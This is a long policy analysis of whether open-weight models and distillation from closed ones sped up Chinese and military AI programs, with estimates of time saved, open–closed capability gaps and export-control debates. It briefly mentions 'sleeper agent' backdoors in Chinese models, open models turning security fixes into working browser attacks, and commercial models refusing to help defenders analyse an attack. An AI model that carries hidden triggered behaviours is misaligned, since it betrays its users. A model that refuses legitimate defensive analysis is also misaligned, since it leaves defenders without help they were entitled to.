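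*White House’s Response to China Lacks Confidence in America* (Alberto) notes that Kratsios published no evidence. Moonshot denied the allegation and said that K3 came from its own innovations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). Other researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

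Some doubted that the claim was technically possible. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute said that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, and that nobody could collect so much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable* also quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, who said that distillation mostly passes on a model's style. He argued that reaching Fable's level takes reinforcement learning on a huge scale, which would be too slow and expensive to do through another company's service, and that everyone would have a K3 if it were easy.

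The timing is a strong argument against Fable as the main source of K3's abilities, because Moonshot had almost certainly finished pretraining such a large model before July. It could still have added some of Fable's answers in the last days of post-training, since fine-tuning is quick. Lambert's point about style may be too general. R1's examples helped the distilled Qwen models solve problems that their base models had failed at, though Fable's customers get less to copy than DeepSeek's engineers could get from R1.

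Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its responses, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. He concluded that Moonshot had trained K3 on data from an older Claude model, not from Fable 5, as Colville reports in *Moonshot, Revisited*. That would fit the campaign Anthropic had described in February. Researchers led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences had found that two earlier models also misidentified themselves, Qwen-Max as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 as a product of OpenAI.

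These slips are fairly good evidence that the training data contained another model's answers, but they don't show who collected those answers. The web is full of chatbot-written text, and Colville mentions that people openly offer collections of Fable's outputs on Hugging Face. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's choice of words, would be better evidence because they can carry over into a model trained on its outputs. Bessent said the government had found American watermarks in many Chinese models, but nobody outside the government can test that claim until it publishes the data.

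The blogger Zvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude, probably including Fable, clearly explained some of K3's gains but nowhere near all of them, and that K3's size accounted for many. He added that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities lay exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models. A sudden gain from Fable should have lifted it above that trend. But if Chinese labs have been learning from American models for years, the trend already includes the benefit.

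Like Anthropic, the other parties to this dispute had something to gain. The Trump administration was considering measures against Chinese models, and Moonshot was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Elon Musk has testified that his own AI company distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok and that the practice is common among AI companies. This makes it more believable that Moonshot did it too, but because other developers could have done the same, distillation is a weaker explanation for why K3 was so much better than their models.

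### How much ability answers can carry

In November 2026 two House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In their foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen wrote that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap. The committees' seven-month investigation included classified briefings and talks with American frontier developers, who have an interest in that conclusion.

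American officials and people close to the Chinese labs disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to NDTV's copy of the November review. Cheung, who is critical of the Chinese labs, calls the role of distillation problematic but "not decisive".

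The committees' finding is most plausible for skills such as programming and tool use, which millions of good answers could improve a great deal. These skills count heavily in the tests people use to compare models, so a lab that copies them may look closer to the frontier than it is. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system but does not end its owner's dependence on frontier AI. Sapien sells data to AI developers and may benefit from that view, but the student models in DeepSeek's and Muennighoff's experiments did all score below their teachers.

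Training on a closed model's answers does not give a lab the base model it needs. Moonshot had to build K3's base before it could have trained K3 on Claude's answers, because there was no open-weight model of that size to start from. A lab also needs chips and software for reinforcement learning, on which Lambert thinks the best results depend. Anthropic makes a similar point in defending export controls. It argues that the Chinese labs' progress depends in significant part on copied capabilities, and that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, so people are wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls have failed. Anthropic has long lobbied for the controls, but its argument is reasonable for labs that train very large models. It hardly applies to a unit like 96941, which needed few chips to train a small model on GPT-3.5's summaries. Such a unit still has to supply any secret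 data itself, as it would with an open-weight base.

A lab that trains on a closed model's outputs has to query the developer's newer models to benefit from each new advance. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic can try to block further requests, but it cannot recall the answers MiniMax has already collected, just as Meta cannot recall the Llama weights it has released.

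## Estimating how much time open models saved

A program that uses an open-weight model, or a closed model's answers, has usually saved itself some work. It may still have saved very little time, because it could have reached the same point by another route. The speed-up is

speed-up = T0 − T1

The speed-up is T0 minus T1, where T1 is the date the program reached a stated capability and T0 is the date it would have reached the same capability by its best other route. Suppose a parking office used an open-weight model to get a letter-drafting program running in May. Without that model, it would have bought a commercial service and had it running in July. The speed-up is two months, even though the open model does nearly all of the drafting.

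A research paper or a contract can give a rough value for T1, but nobody can observe T0, the time the program would have needed without the open model. To estimate it, an analyst has to list the other routes the program could have taken, estimate how long each would have taken, and use the fastest.

The date on which the program was ready to start also matters. Call it P, and suppose that the open model came out on date O, the best substitute came out on date B, and adapting either one takes equally long. The adaptation time then cancels out:

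speed-up = max(P, B) − max(P, O)

Here max means the later of the two dates. A program that was ready before either model came out gains the whole interval between them, while one that starts after the substitute has appeared gains nothing, even if it uses the open model for everything. If the substitute needs extra work, the time for that work is added to the speed-up. The speed-up can be negative if the substitute suits the task better.

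### What counts of uses and computation leave out

Haver found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in Chinese military procurement documents. DeepSeek was clearly popular with buyers, but many of them would have named Qwen if DeepSeek had not existed. In its November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Even if that is right, we can't tell from it whether the attacker would have needed another day or another year with a different model.

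The computation a team avoids by using an open model is a better measure of the money it saves than of the time. Meta did more than 99.9 per cent of the computation behind ChatBIT, but if a similar base model was free to download a month later, the Chinese team saved only a month. Avoided computation can also understate the time saved. DeepSeek needed only about 5,000 chip-hours to generate the examples for its distilled models, but a laboratory without a teacher model like R1 might have taken many months to reach the same level.

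### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that analysts should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older software or a web search. Their test has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who is behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

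Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven studies of misuse and found six of them too incomplete to show that open models had increased the risk, though they did not call those studies wrong. The paper's 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta, who later played down ChatBIT, and several people who worked for organisations that publish or host open models. These people had some interest in a test that requires more evidence from critics, but the comparison with substitutes is still sound.

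The marginal risk from open models depends on the use and the date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues considered it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and nobody had documented a successful attack with an open model. They considered it high for fake sexual images of real people. Their judgement about software is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running summary of the group's research, describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open model from Zhipu (now called Z.ai). The model turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 each.

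The test also doesn't specify which baseline to use. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that marginal-risk comparisons can mislead unless analysts share a baseline, which is often hard to establish. Suppose five developers release equally good models, one a month. If only the first had withheld its weights, a rival would have waited one month for the next model. If all five had withheld theirs, the rival might have needed two years to train its own. Each release therefore saved the rival a month at most, given the other four, although the five together may have saved it two years. Analysts estimating the time saved need to state whether their baseline excludes one release or all of them.

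### Commey's model of substitutes

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, put the comparison with substitutes into a formula. Suppose that a developer withholds a model, and that a rival finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of s a year. In a very short time dt, the chance that it finds one is s × dt. The chance that it still has none after t years is

e^(−st)

A release would have given the rival the capability at once, so the formula also gives the share of the release's benefit that substitutes have not yet matched after t years. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year, about 39 per cent is unmatched after one year and 15 per cent after two. These figures are averages over many imagined rivals, since any single rival either has a substitute by then or doesn't.

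The average wait for a substitute is 1/s years, or about 12.6 months at a rate of 0.95. This is also the expected speed-up for a program ready to start on release day.

Commey assumed the rate of 0.95 and did not measure it. In other examples in the same paper he gives the adversary rates of 0.2, 2 and 4, with very different results:

| Assumed rate a year | Average wait | Unmatched after one year | Unmatched after two years |
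|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 years | 82% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 12.6 months | 39% | 15% |
| 2 | 6 months | 14% | 2% |
| 4 | 3 months | 2% | less than 0.1% |

Anyone who quotes the 39 per cent as a finding about China or Russia is quoting an assumption.

A rival usually has several routes at once, such as training its own model, stealing one, distilling a closed one or waiting for a foreign release. If the routes are independent, their rates add. To illustrate with an invented split, suppose foreign releases contribute 0.5 per year to the total of 0.95, and all other routes contribute 0.45. Without foreign releases, the average wait would rise from about 13 months to about 27.

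The formula is simple because Commey leaves a good deal out:

- The rate never changes, although strong open models came out far more often in 2025 than in early 2023.
- The routes are independent. In reality one event, such as a chip embargo or a published discovery, can slow or speed up several of them together.
- A substitute is either adequate or useless, so a model that does half the job counts for nothing.
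- In the basic version, a released model is useful from the first day. Commey also tries delays of up to nine months, which is more realistic for a model like Kimi K3 that few organisations have the hardware to run.
- Rivals do not compete for the same chips or learn from one another.

Commey focuses on who has to wait when a model is withheld. He assumes that ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain public software, take an average of 17 months to find a substitute (a rate of 0.70 a year). Withholding a model that is equally useful to both sides would then delay defenders more than a well-equipped adversary. He cites a case from July 2026, when Hugging Face staff were investigating a break-in by an AI agent. The commercial models they tried refused to analyse the attack commands, so they finished the investigation with their own copy of an open model, GLM-5.2.

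That advantage for defenders disappears if the model is much more useful for attack. In one of Commey's examples, the adversary finds substitutes four times as fast as the defender, but the model is worth five times as much to the adversary, so the release still adds slightly more to the adversary's capability than to the defender's.

He also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 7.7 per cent of the combinations when he kept the assumptions within narrow limits and in 32.3 per cent when he widened them. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. The model helps identify which quantities a decision depends on, but it can't estimate how long any real program would have waited.

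### A tool like ChatBIT

The ChatBIT team could have started using the first Llama around the beginning of March 2023, when its weights leaked. Several models that could have replaced it were released later that year. The dates and scores below come from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Release date in 2023 | Model | Developer | ECI score |
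|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Falcon-40B | Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates | 103.5 |
| 1 June | Baichuan-7B | Baichuan, China | 89.8 |
| 11 July | Baichuan-13B | Baichuan, China | no score |
| 18 July | Llama 2 13B | Meta, United States | 105.3 |
| 28 September | Qwen-14B | Alibaba, China | 112.4 |
| 2 November | Yi-34B | 01.AI, China | 117.4 |

Qwen-14B was clearly an adequate substitute for Llama 2 13B. It was about the same size, scored higher and was far better at Chinese. Baichuan-13B, available in July, might have been good enough, though the smaller Baichuan model was weak. Falcon-40B was available even earlier, but it needs about three times as much memory as a 13-billion-parameter model.

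If Meta had kept Llama's weights private and other developers had still released their models when they did, a team ready to start in early March 2023 would have waited a little over four months for Baichuan-13B or nearly seven for Qwen-14B. A team ready to start in October would not have had to wait for either. Llama's release therefore saved between zero and seven months.

The start date would narrow this range, but the team did not publish it. The team may have saved time even though the ChatBIT paper appeared in June 2024, nine months after Qwen-14B. According to Cheung, Chinese journals often take a year or more to publish papers. The team also compared its model with Vicuna, which came out in the spring of 2023. If the researchers did the work between April and June 2023, they were three to six months ahead of Qwen-14B.

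However, some of the substitutes drew on Llama. Alibaba adopted Llama's approach for Qwen, and Yi uses Llama's architecture. This breaks Commey's assumption that the routes were independent, because removing Llama might also have delayed its replacements. The length of that delay depends on what Meta withholds. If Meta had withheld only the weights, Alibaba could still have copied the architecture from Meta's paper. If Meta had published nothing, Alibaba's engineers would have had to work out more of the design by trial and error. Assuming this took them three to six months, Qwen-14B would have come out between December 2023 and March 2024, and the team that was ready in March 2023 would have waited 10 to 13 months.

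By then a determined state would probably have trained its own base model. Meta needed 135,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the 13-billion-parameter Llama, equivalent to four weeks on 200 chips. If preparing the text, writing the software and recovering from failed runs took another 5 to 11 months, the model would have been ready in 6 to 12 months. This limits how much time open releases could have saved, even compared with a world that had none, at least for a program that somebody was willing to fund. A small academic team with one municipal grant might have given up.

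This history allows only a very imprecise estimate of Commey's rate, because it provides a single wait. About seven months passed between the leak of Llama and Qwen-14B, which suggests a rate of 1.7 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 6.3 a year, equivalent to average waits of anywhere from two months to more than 20 years.

### A developer without its own base

A company or university may want to offer a large model as good as DeepSeek's V3 but have never pretrained one. Rakuten was probably in this position. V3 came out on 26 December 2024 with an ECI score of 133.1, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 passed that score on 12 July 2025. Without V3, a developer that was ready on the day of its release would therefore have waited at most six and a half months for an alternative. But Moonshot had V3's design to work from and might have needed longer without it. OpenAI's open model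 gpt-oss-120b, released on 5 August, also scored well above V3.

If V3 were the only model missing, the speed-up would be between zero and about seven months. Rakuten launched its model in March 2026. Unless Rakuten started work before the summer of 2025, using V3 saved it no time compared with using Kimi K2, though V3 may have been cheaper to run or easier to adapt.

The estimate is much higher if the developer would otherwise have had no comparable open base. Repeating V3's training would take almost four months on 1,000 chips. A newcomer also has to hire specialists, collect trillions of tokens and learn from smaller runs. If this preparation takes 6 to 18 months and the final run succeeds at the first attempt, downloading a base saves the developer 10 to 22 months. A developer with only 100 chips could realistically train only a weaker model, or none.

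### A frontier lab

DeepSeek's cost figures show how little time a frontier lab saves by starting from another developer's weights. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which cost about $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said this covered only the official training run, not the earlier research and trial runs that settled the architecture, algorithms and data, though many people took it as the price of building V3. Staff salaries, the preparation of the training text and the later work on R1 were additional costs.

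Kapoor and colleagues estimate that renting the chips to train every version of Llama 2 would have cost around $6 million in early 2024. Starting from an open-weight model like this can save a few million dollars of chip time, which is a lot for a university but not for a lab trying to lead the field.

Training V3 took the equivalent of 58 days on 2,000 chips. A lab with that many chips could have saved at most about two months if an equally good base had been free to download. DeepSeek had no such base. Six months later, Moonshot could have started from V3's public weights, but it pretrained Kimi K2 itself. Epoch AI estimates that this took 3.0 × 10^24 operations, nearly as many as the 3.3 × 10^24 for V3. Moonshot's decision suggests that it valued choosing its own design more than saving the time.

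Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training GPT-5 took about twenty times as much computation as training V3. For a model like GPT-5, starting from a base like V3 would therefore have saved at most six days of a four-month training run.

Published methods may save more time, because they reduce the trial runs that DeepSeek's figure excludes. Nobody outside the company knows how much chip time those runs took. If they took between one and four times as much as the final run, they would have occupied 2,000 chips for about two to eight months. A lab that could skip between a quarter and a half of its own trials by reading competitors' papers and inspecting their models would then save between two weeks and four months. Both the multiple and the share of trials skipped are guesses, and a lab could get much of this benefit from papers alone.

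| Program | If one release were missing | If no comparable open release existed | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT-type tool, 2023 | 0 to 7 months | 6 to 12 months | When the team was ready to start |
| Developer without its own base, aiming at V3's level | 0 to 7 months | 10 to 22 months | Access to 1,000 chips and a successful first run |
| Frontier lab with 2,000 chips, aiming at V3's level | 0 to 2 months | Up to 6 months, mostly from published methods | How many trial runs the lab could skip |

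The developer in the middle row gains the most because it wants to use a large model but lacks the experience to make one. The ChatBIT team needed only a small base model, which others could soon supply, and the frontier lab could make its own.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models limits how capable a model any follower can download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured the gap for each day by taking the open model with the highest ECI score and counting the days since the last date on which the best model of the time was not significantly better.

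Epoch AI used a lenient test of whether an open model had caught up. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and an open model passed if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The average difference in capability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure therefore probably makes open models look closer than they are.

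Epoch AI gives two more reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models, and a model without enough public results gets no score.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached somewhat different figures. It put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring, and later found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 from February in cyber skills.

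*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. It reports that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The institute also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

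AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also warns that its findings do not apply to other abilities or predict how soon open models will match the big jumps in April from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Tester and date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
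| CAISI, May 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The House committees concluded in November 2026 that no one can still assume a safe six-month lead over Chinese models in critical areas of national security, above all in cyber. They relied on an unnamed American frontier developer, which had reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model from five months earlier. Zhipu's model was evidently GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu had delayed releasing the model's weights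 by two weeks because of its hacking ability.

Epoch AI's October estimate of the same model's lag is six to seven months, based on an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which also test how well a model builds attacks. The two estimates differ by only a month or two, and neither method is precise enough to settle so small a difference. The committees' source sells models that compete with Zhipu's and may have used a test on which GLM-5.3 does especially well. The committees' claim is a reasonable warning that six months is no longer a safe minimum, but it does not show that open models have caught up. The Decoder reported that in a joint British and American test of building attacks on the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

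The gap also depends on what the closed labs have recently released. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. After OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, DeepSeek's R1 followed in four months, though it did not fully catch up. A rival that counts on a steady lag may have to wait longer than it expects after the next big advance.

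### A rival that only follows open releases

A rival that relies on open models lags behind the best closed models by the gap between open and closed models plus the time it needs to put a model into service. If the gap is 4 to 8 months, and ordering, installing and testing take another 3 to 9, its staff work with abilities that the best closed models had 7 to 17 months earlier. This delay hardly matters for sorting reports, but it matters more in cyber operations, where defenders can use that time to find and fix the flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit.

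The rival's opponent also needs time to put a new model into use, and a difference in procurement speed can outweigh the gap between the models' release dates. Suppose the American forces take a year to approve a new closed model, and the PLA takes three months to install an open one released six months later. The PLA would then have the capability in use after nine months, three months before the Americans. PLA buyers mentioned DeepSeek in a procurement document within weeks of R1's release, which shows that they can request a new model quickly, but not how long they take to install one.

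A follower may also get more use out of a weaker model because it is cheap. At advertised prices, one long attack on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in a single attempt, but an attacker could afford 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

The time a country saves by using open models is its own lag behind the frontier minus the open models' lag. If its own models are 18 months behind and the open ones are six months behind, open releases put it 12 months ahead of where it would otherwise be. Russia may be in roughly this position, though nobody has measured its lag on these scales. The calculation is different for China because Chinese companies make the leading open models. In China's case, the gap between open models and the frontier mostly measures how far its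 own industry trails the American one.

### The missing evidence

No public study compares how well a military unit performs with an open-weight model and with the best substitute. Such a study would give similar groups of officers the same exercise but different tools, then measure their errors and how long they took. Including a group with no language model would show whether the tools help at all. Armies may have run such trials in secret. The public tests do not measure a unit's performance. Even AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that does well there might fail against a guarded network.

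Outsiders could do part of this work by fine-tuning the first Llama, Baichuan-13B and Qwen-14B on the same set of military questions and having specialists check the answers for errors. Vicuna's training cost about $300, so fine-tuning three models would be affordable. The results would show whether the substitutes available in 2023 were adequate for a tool like ChatBIT, and when the first adequate one appeared.

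Commey lists six quantities that his model requires and nobody has measured. One is the time that well-resourced actors take to find an adequate substitute by any route, which any estimate of speed-up depends on. He wants developers and governments to keep records from the day of each release, including which substitutes were available and when. For rival programs, the most useful records would be the date a team began, the other models it tried and the reasons for its choice. The estimate for ChatBIT, the best-known military case, can't be narrower than zero to seven months until a member of the team publishes its start date.

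## Whether withholding weights would have delayed these programs

Restriction advocates believe that rival programs would be further behind today if developers had kept their weights private. For that to be right, five things have to be true:

- Rivals used the open models.
- The models gave them something they lacked.
- No adequate substitute was about to appear.
- Somebody was able to withhold the weights.
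- The delay was worth what it would have cost everyone else.

An opponent needs to refute only one of them.

### What rivals used and what they lacked

Rivals almost certainly used open models, at least in research. The ChatBIT team and researchers at two state arms groups wrote about their work with Llama. Opponents reply that papers and tenders are evidence of experiments and intentions, not of a stronger army. That objection is fair, but it concerns how much the rivals gained, not whether they used the models.

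How much an open-weight model helps depends on what its users lacked. The ChatBIT team could collect its own dialogues but had no pretrained model, and Llama provided one for free. The PLA as a whole is short of other things, such as realistic combat data and officers with enough experience to reject bad advice, and Llama could supply neither. Llama therefore removed a real obstacle for a small laboratory, but one the Chinese state could have removed at little cost.

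Competing labs needed to know how to design and train models more than they needed the weights. NTIA warned in 2024 that developers in rival countries could learn this from open models, and noted that leading labs had already used Llama 2's architecture and training process to build models with similar capabilities. Much of that knowledge was in Meta's papers, so to delay these labs, Meta would have had to withhold its methods as well as its weights.

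### How soon a substitute would have come

If Meta alone had withheld Llama, the ChatBIT team would have waited at most about seven months for a Chinese model. If every American developer had withheld its models, the wait might not have been much longer, because the early substitutes came from China and Abu Dhabi. A longer delay would have required developers in China, France and the Emirates to withhold theirs too, and no American law could have forced them to do so.

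On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. The next day, Lawfare reported, the Chinese lab Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Zhipu must have finished the model before the order, though it may have timed the release to take advantage of it. Foreign users who had lost Fable 5 could therefore get a substitute within a day, but a weaker one, only about as good as an American model from the previous December.

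The other event was Anthropic's decision in April to keep its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking ability. Zhipu's open GLM-5.3 came close to that ability five to seven months later, depending on the estimate. Withholding the best model of the day can therefore still delay others' access to its abilities by months rather than years. Meta's early Llama models were never the best of their day, so withholding them would probably have achieved less.

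### What each instrument could have stopped

Licence terms bind only people whom the developer can sue, so Meta's ban on military use did not hold back the PLA.

The US government first tried to control weights in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. As the magazine Reason explained, the framework created a worldwide licensing system for closed models and the chips used to train and run them. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published weights, because the department judged that their economic and social benefits currently outweighed their risks.

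The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the department announced it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Accounts of its legal status since then differ slightly. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) treats the control on weights as rescinded that month. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in June 2026 on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was "not enforcing" the earlier controls on models, which could mean that some of the text had not been formally rescinded.

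Even a version that covered published weights would have missed the models the PLA used, because the threshold was so high:

| Model | Estimated training operations | How far below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B, the likely base of ChatBIT | 7.8 × 10^22 | About 1,300 times |
| Llama 2 70B, in NORINCO's design | 8.4 × 10^23 | About 120 times |
| DeepSeek V3, the base of R1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 30 times |
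| Largest Chinese models, October 2026 | 2 × 10^25 | About 5 times |

A threshold low enough to cover the first Llama would have covered training runs that cost about $200,000, and the government would have had to license the work of universities and small companies.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied partly on a regulation about goods that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which is close to what restriction advocates worry about. Mondaq calls the legal theory novel because the Commerce Department had never before treated access to a model as an export.

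The letter worked because Fable was closed, so Anthropic could still switch it off three days after releasing it on 9 June. If Anthropic had published the weights at release, people all over the world could have had copies within those three days. American export rules have also long excluded much of the information and software that is already public. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

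The government has to act before an open model is published, so officials need to know what the model can do while it is still private. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary system in which frontier labs disclose their models for a security review. A White House official said the system was ready by the 1 August deadline but gave no details. A developer determined to publish could presumably decline to take part.

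A compulsory licence would face a constitutional challenge. American courts have treated computer code as speech, and they rarely let the government forbid speech in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system. Litigation alone could take longer than the delay the government hoped to gain.

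Chip controls apply earlier still, before there are any weights to publish. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely in foreign data centres. A recent essay in Just Security accepts that export controls can delay rivals, but argues that they can't determine who leads in AI once open releases have spread know-how around the world. Both points seem right, since chip controls can't restrict models that are already trained.

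### Washington's debate over Chinese models

Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have usually been Chinese. An American company that withholds its weights no longer deprives the PLA of a model to build on, because the PLA can use DeepSeek or Qwen. The debate in Washington has so shifted from the release of American weights to the use of Chinese models by Americans.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most direct threat to the Chinese labs on 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot presented Kimi K3. He wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for companies that copy American models on an industrial scale. Anyone supplying controlled American goods or technology to a foreign organisation on the Entity List needs a licence. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Bessent and the White House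 science adviser, Michael Kratsios, favoured a harsh approach, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was said to be more sympathetic to keeping Chinese models available.

Zhipu's case suggests that putting a company on the US Entity List does little to stop it from releasing a model. Zhipu was already listed when it published GLM-5.3, which US government testers called the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. A listing can make it harder to get chips and work with American suppliers, and GLM-5.3 might have been better or come sooner without it. But it doesn't prevent a company from posting a model's weights online or a PLA contractor from downloading them.

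The industry letter against restricting open models, which Nvidia organised, appeared two days after Bessent's post. OpenAI and Google, which mostly sell closed models, eventually signed it. The letter warned of "premature restrictions" and argued that open weights let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. It conceded that developers cannot control weights once they release them. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, also opposed a ban but wanted a federal agency to test all models for safety, wherever they come from.

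McGuire told Rogin and Frankel that the problem with open-source Chinese models "is not that they're open-source" but that they are Chinese. He worries about propaganda and about "sleeper agents", hidden behaviours that a particular input could later trigger in important American software. These are dangers to people who use Chinese models, and they don't affect how quickly the PLA gets its tools.

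In September a bill advanced in Congress to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October an order that bars DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies became public. The House committees' November report went further and made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* and Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describe the main ones:

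- Ban all Chinese-developed models, not just DeepSeek's, from federal systems and from work on federal contracts.
- Remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.
- Create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers can see where they came from.
- Evaluate Chinese models systematically.
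- Build an American open-weight initiative.

The report also has sections on sharing threat information, penalising illicit copying and working with allies. The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it.

In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) finds the report vague about the specific risks to companies. The chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but he suspects this is true of any AI system. DoorDash, one of the three companies the committees examined, told them it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Uren strongly supports the American initiative because companies will keep choosing Chinese models as long as they have no good alternative. American models can cost up to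 30 times as much per token when customers use them through the developer's service. Some buyers may still move away from Chinese models. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk.

None of the restrictions on use would take a model away from the PLA. They could slow the Chinese labs indirectly, by driving away customers and reducing the prestige that attracts investors and engineers. The effect would probably be small, since the labs earn nothing directly when an American company runs free weights on its own servers, and the chairmen themselves write that state funds help cover the labs' losses.

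The proposed initiative could even help rival programs. It would combine public computing power and shared testing with "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, so American developers could distil closed models with permission and publish the result. The published model would contain some of the American capabilities that the committees complain China extracts through fake accounts. If it were better than the best Chinese open model, the PLA could benefit from downloading it too.

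### Beijing's choice

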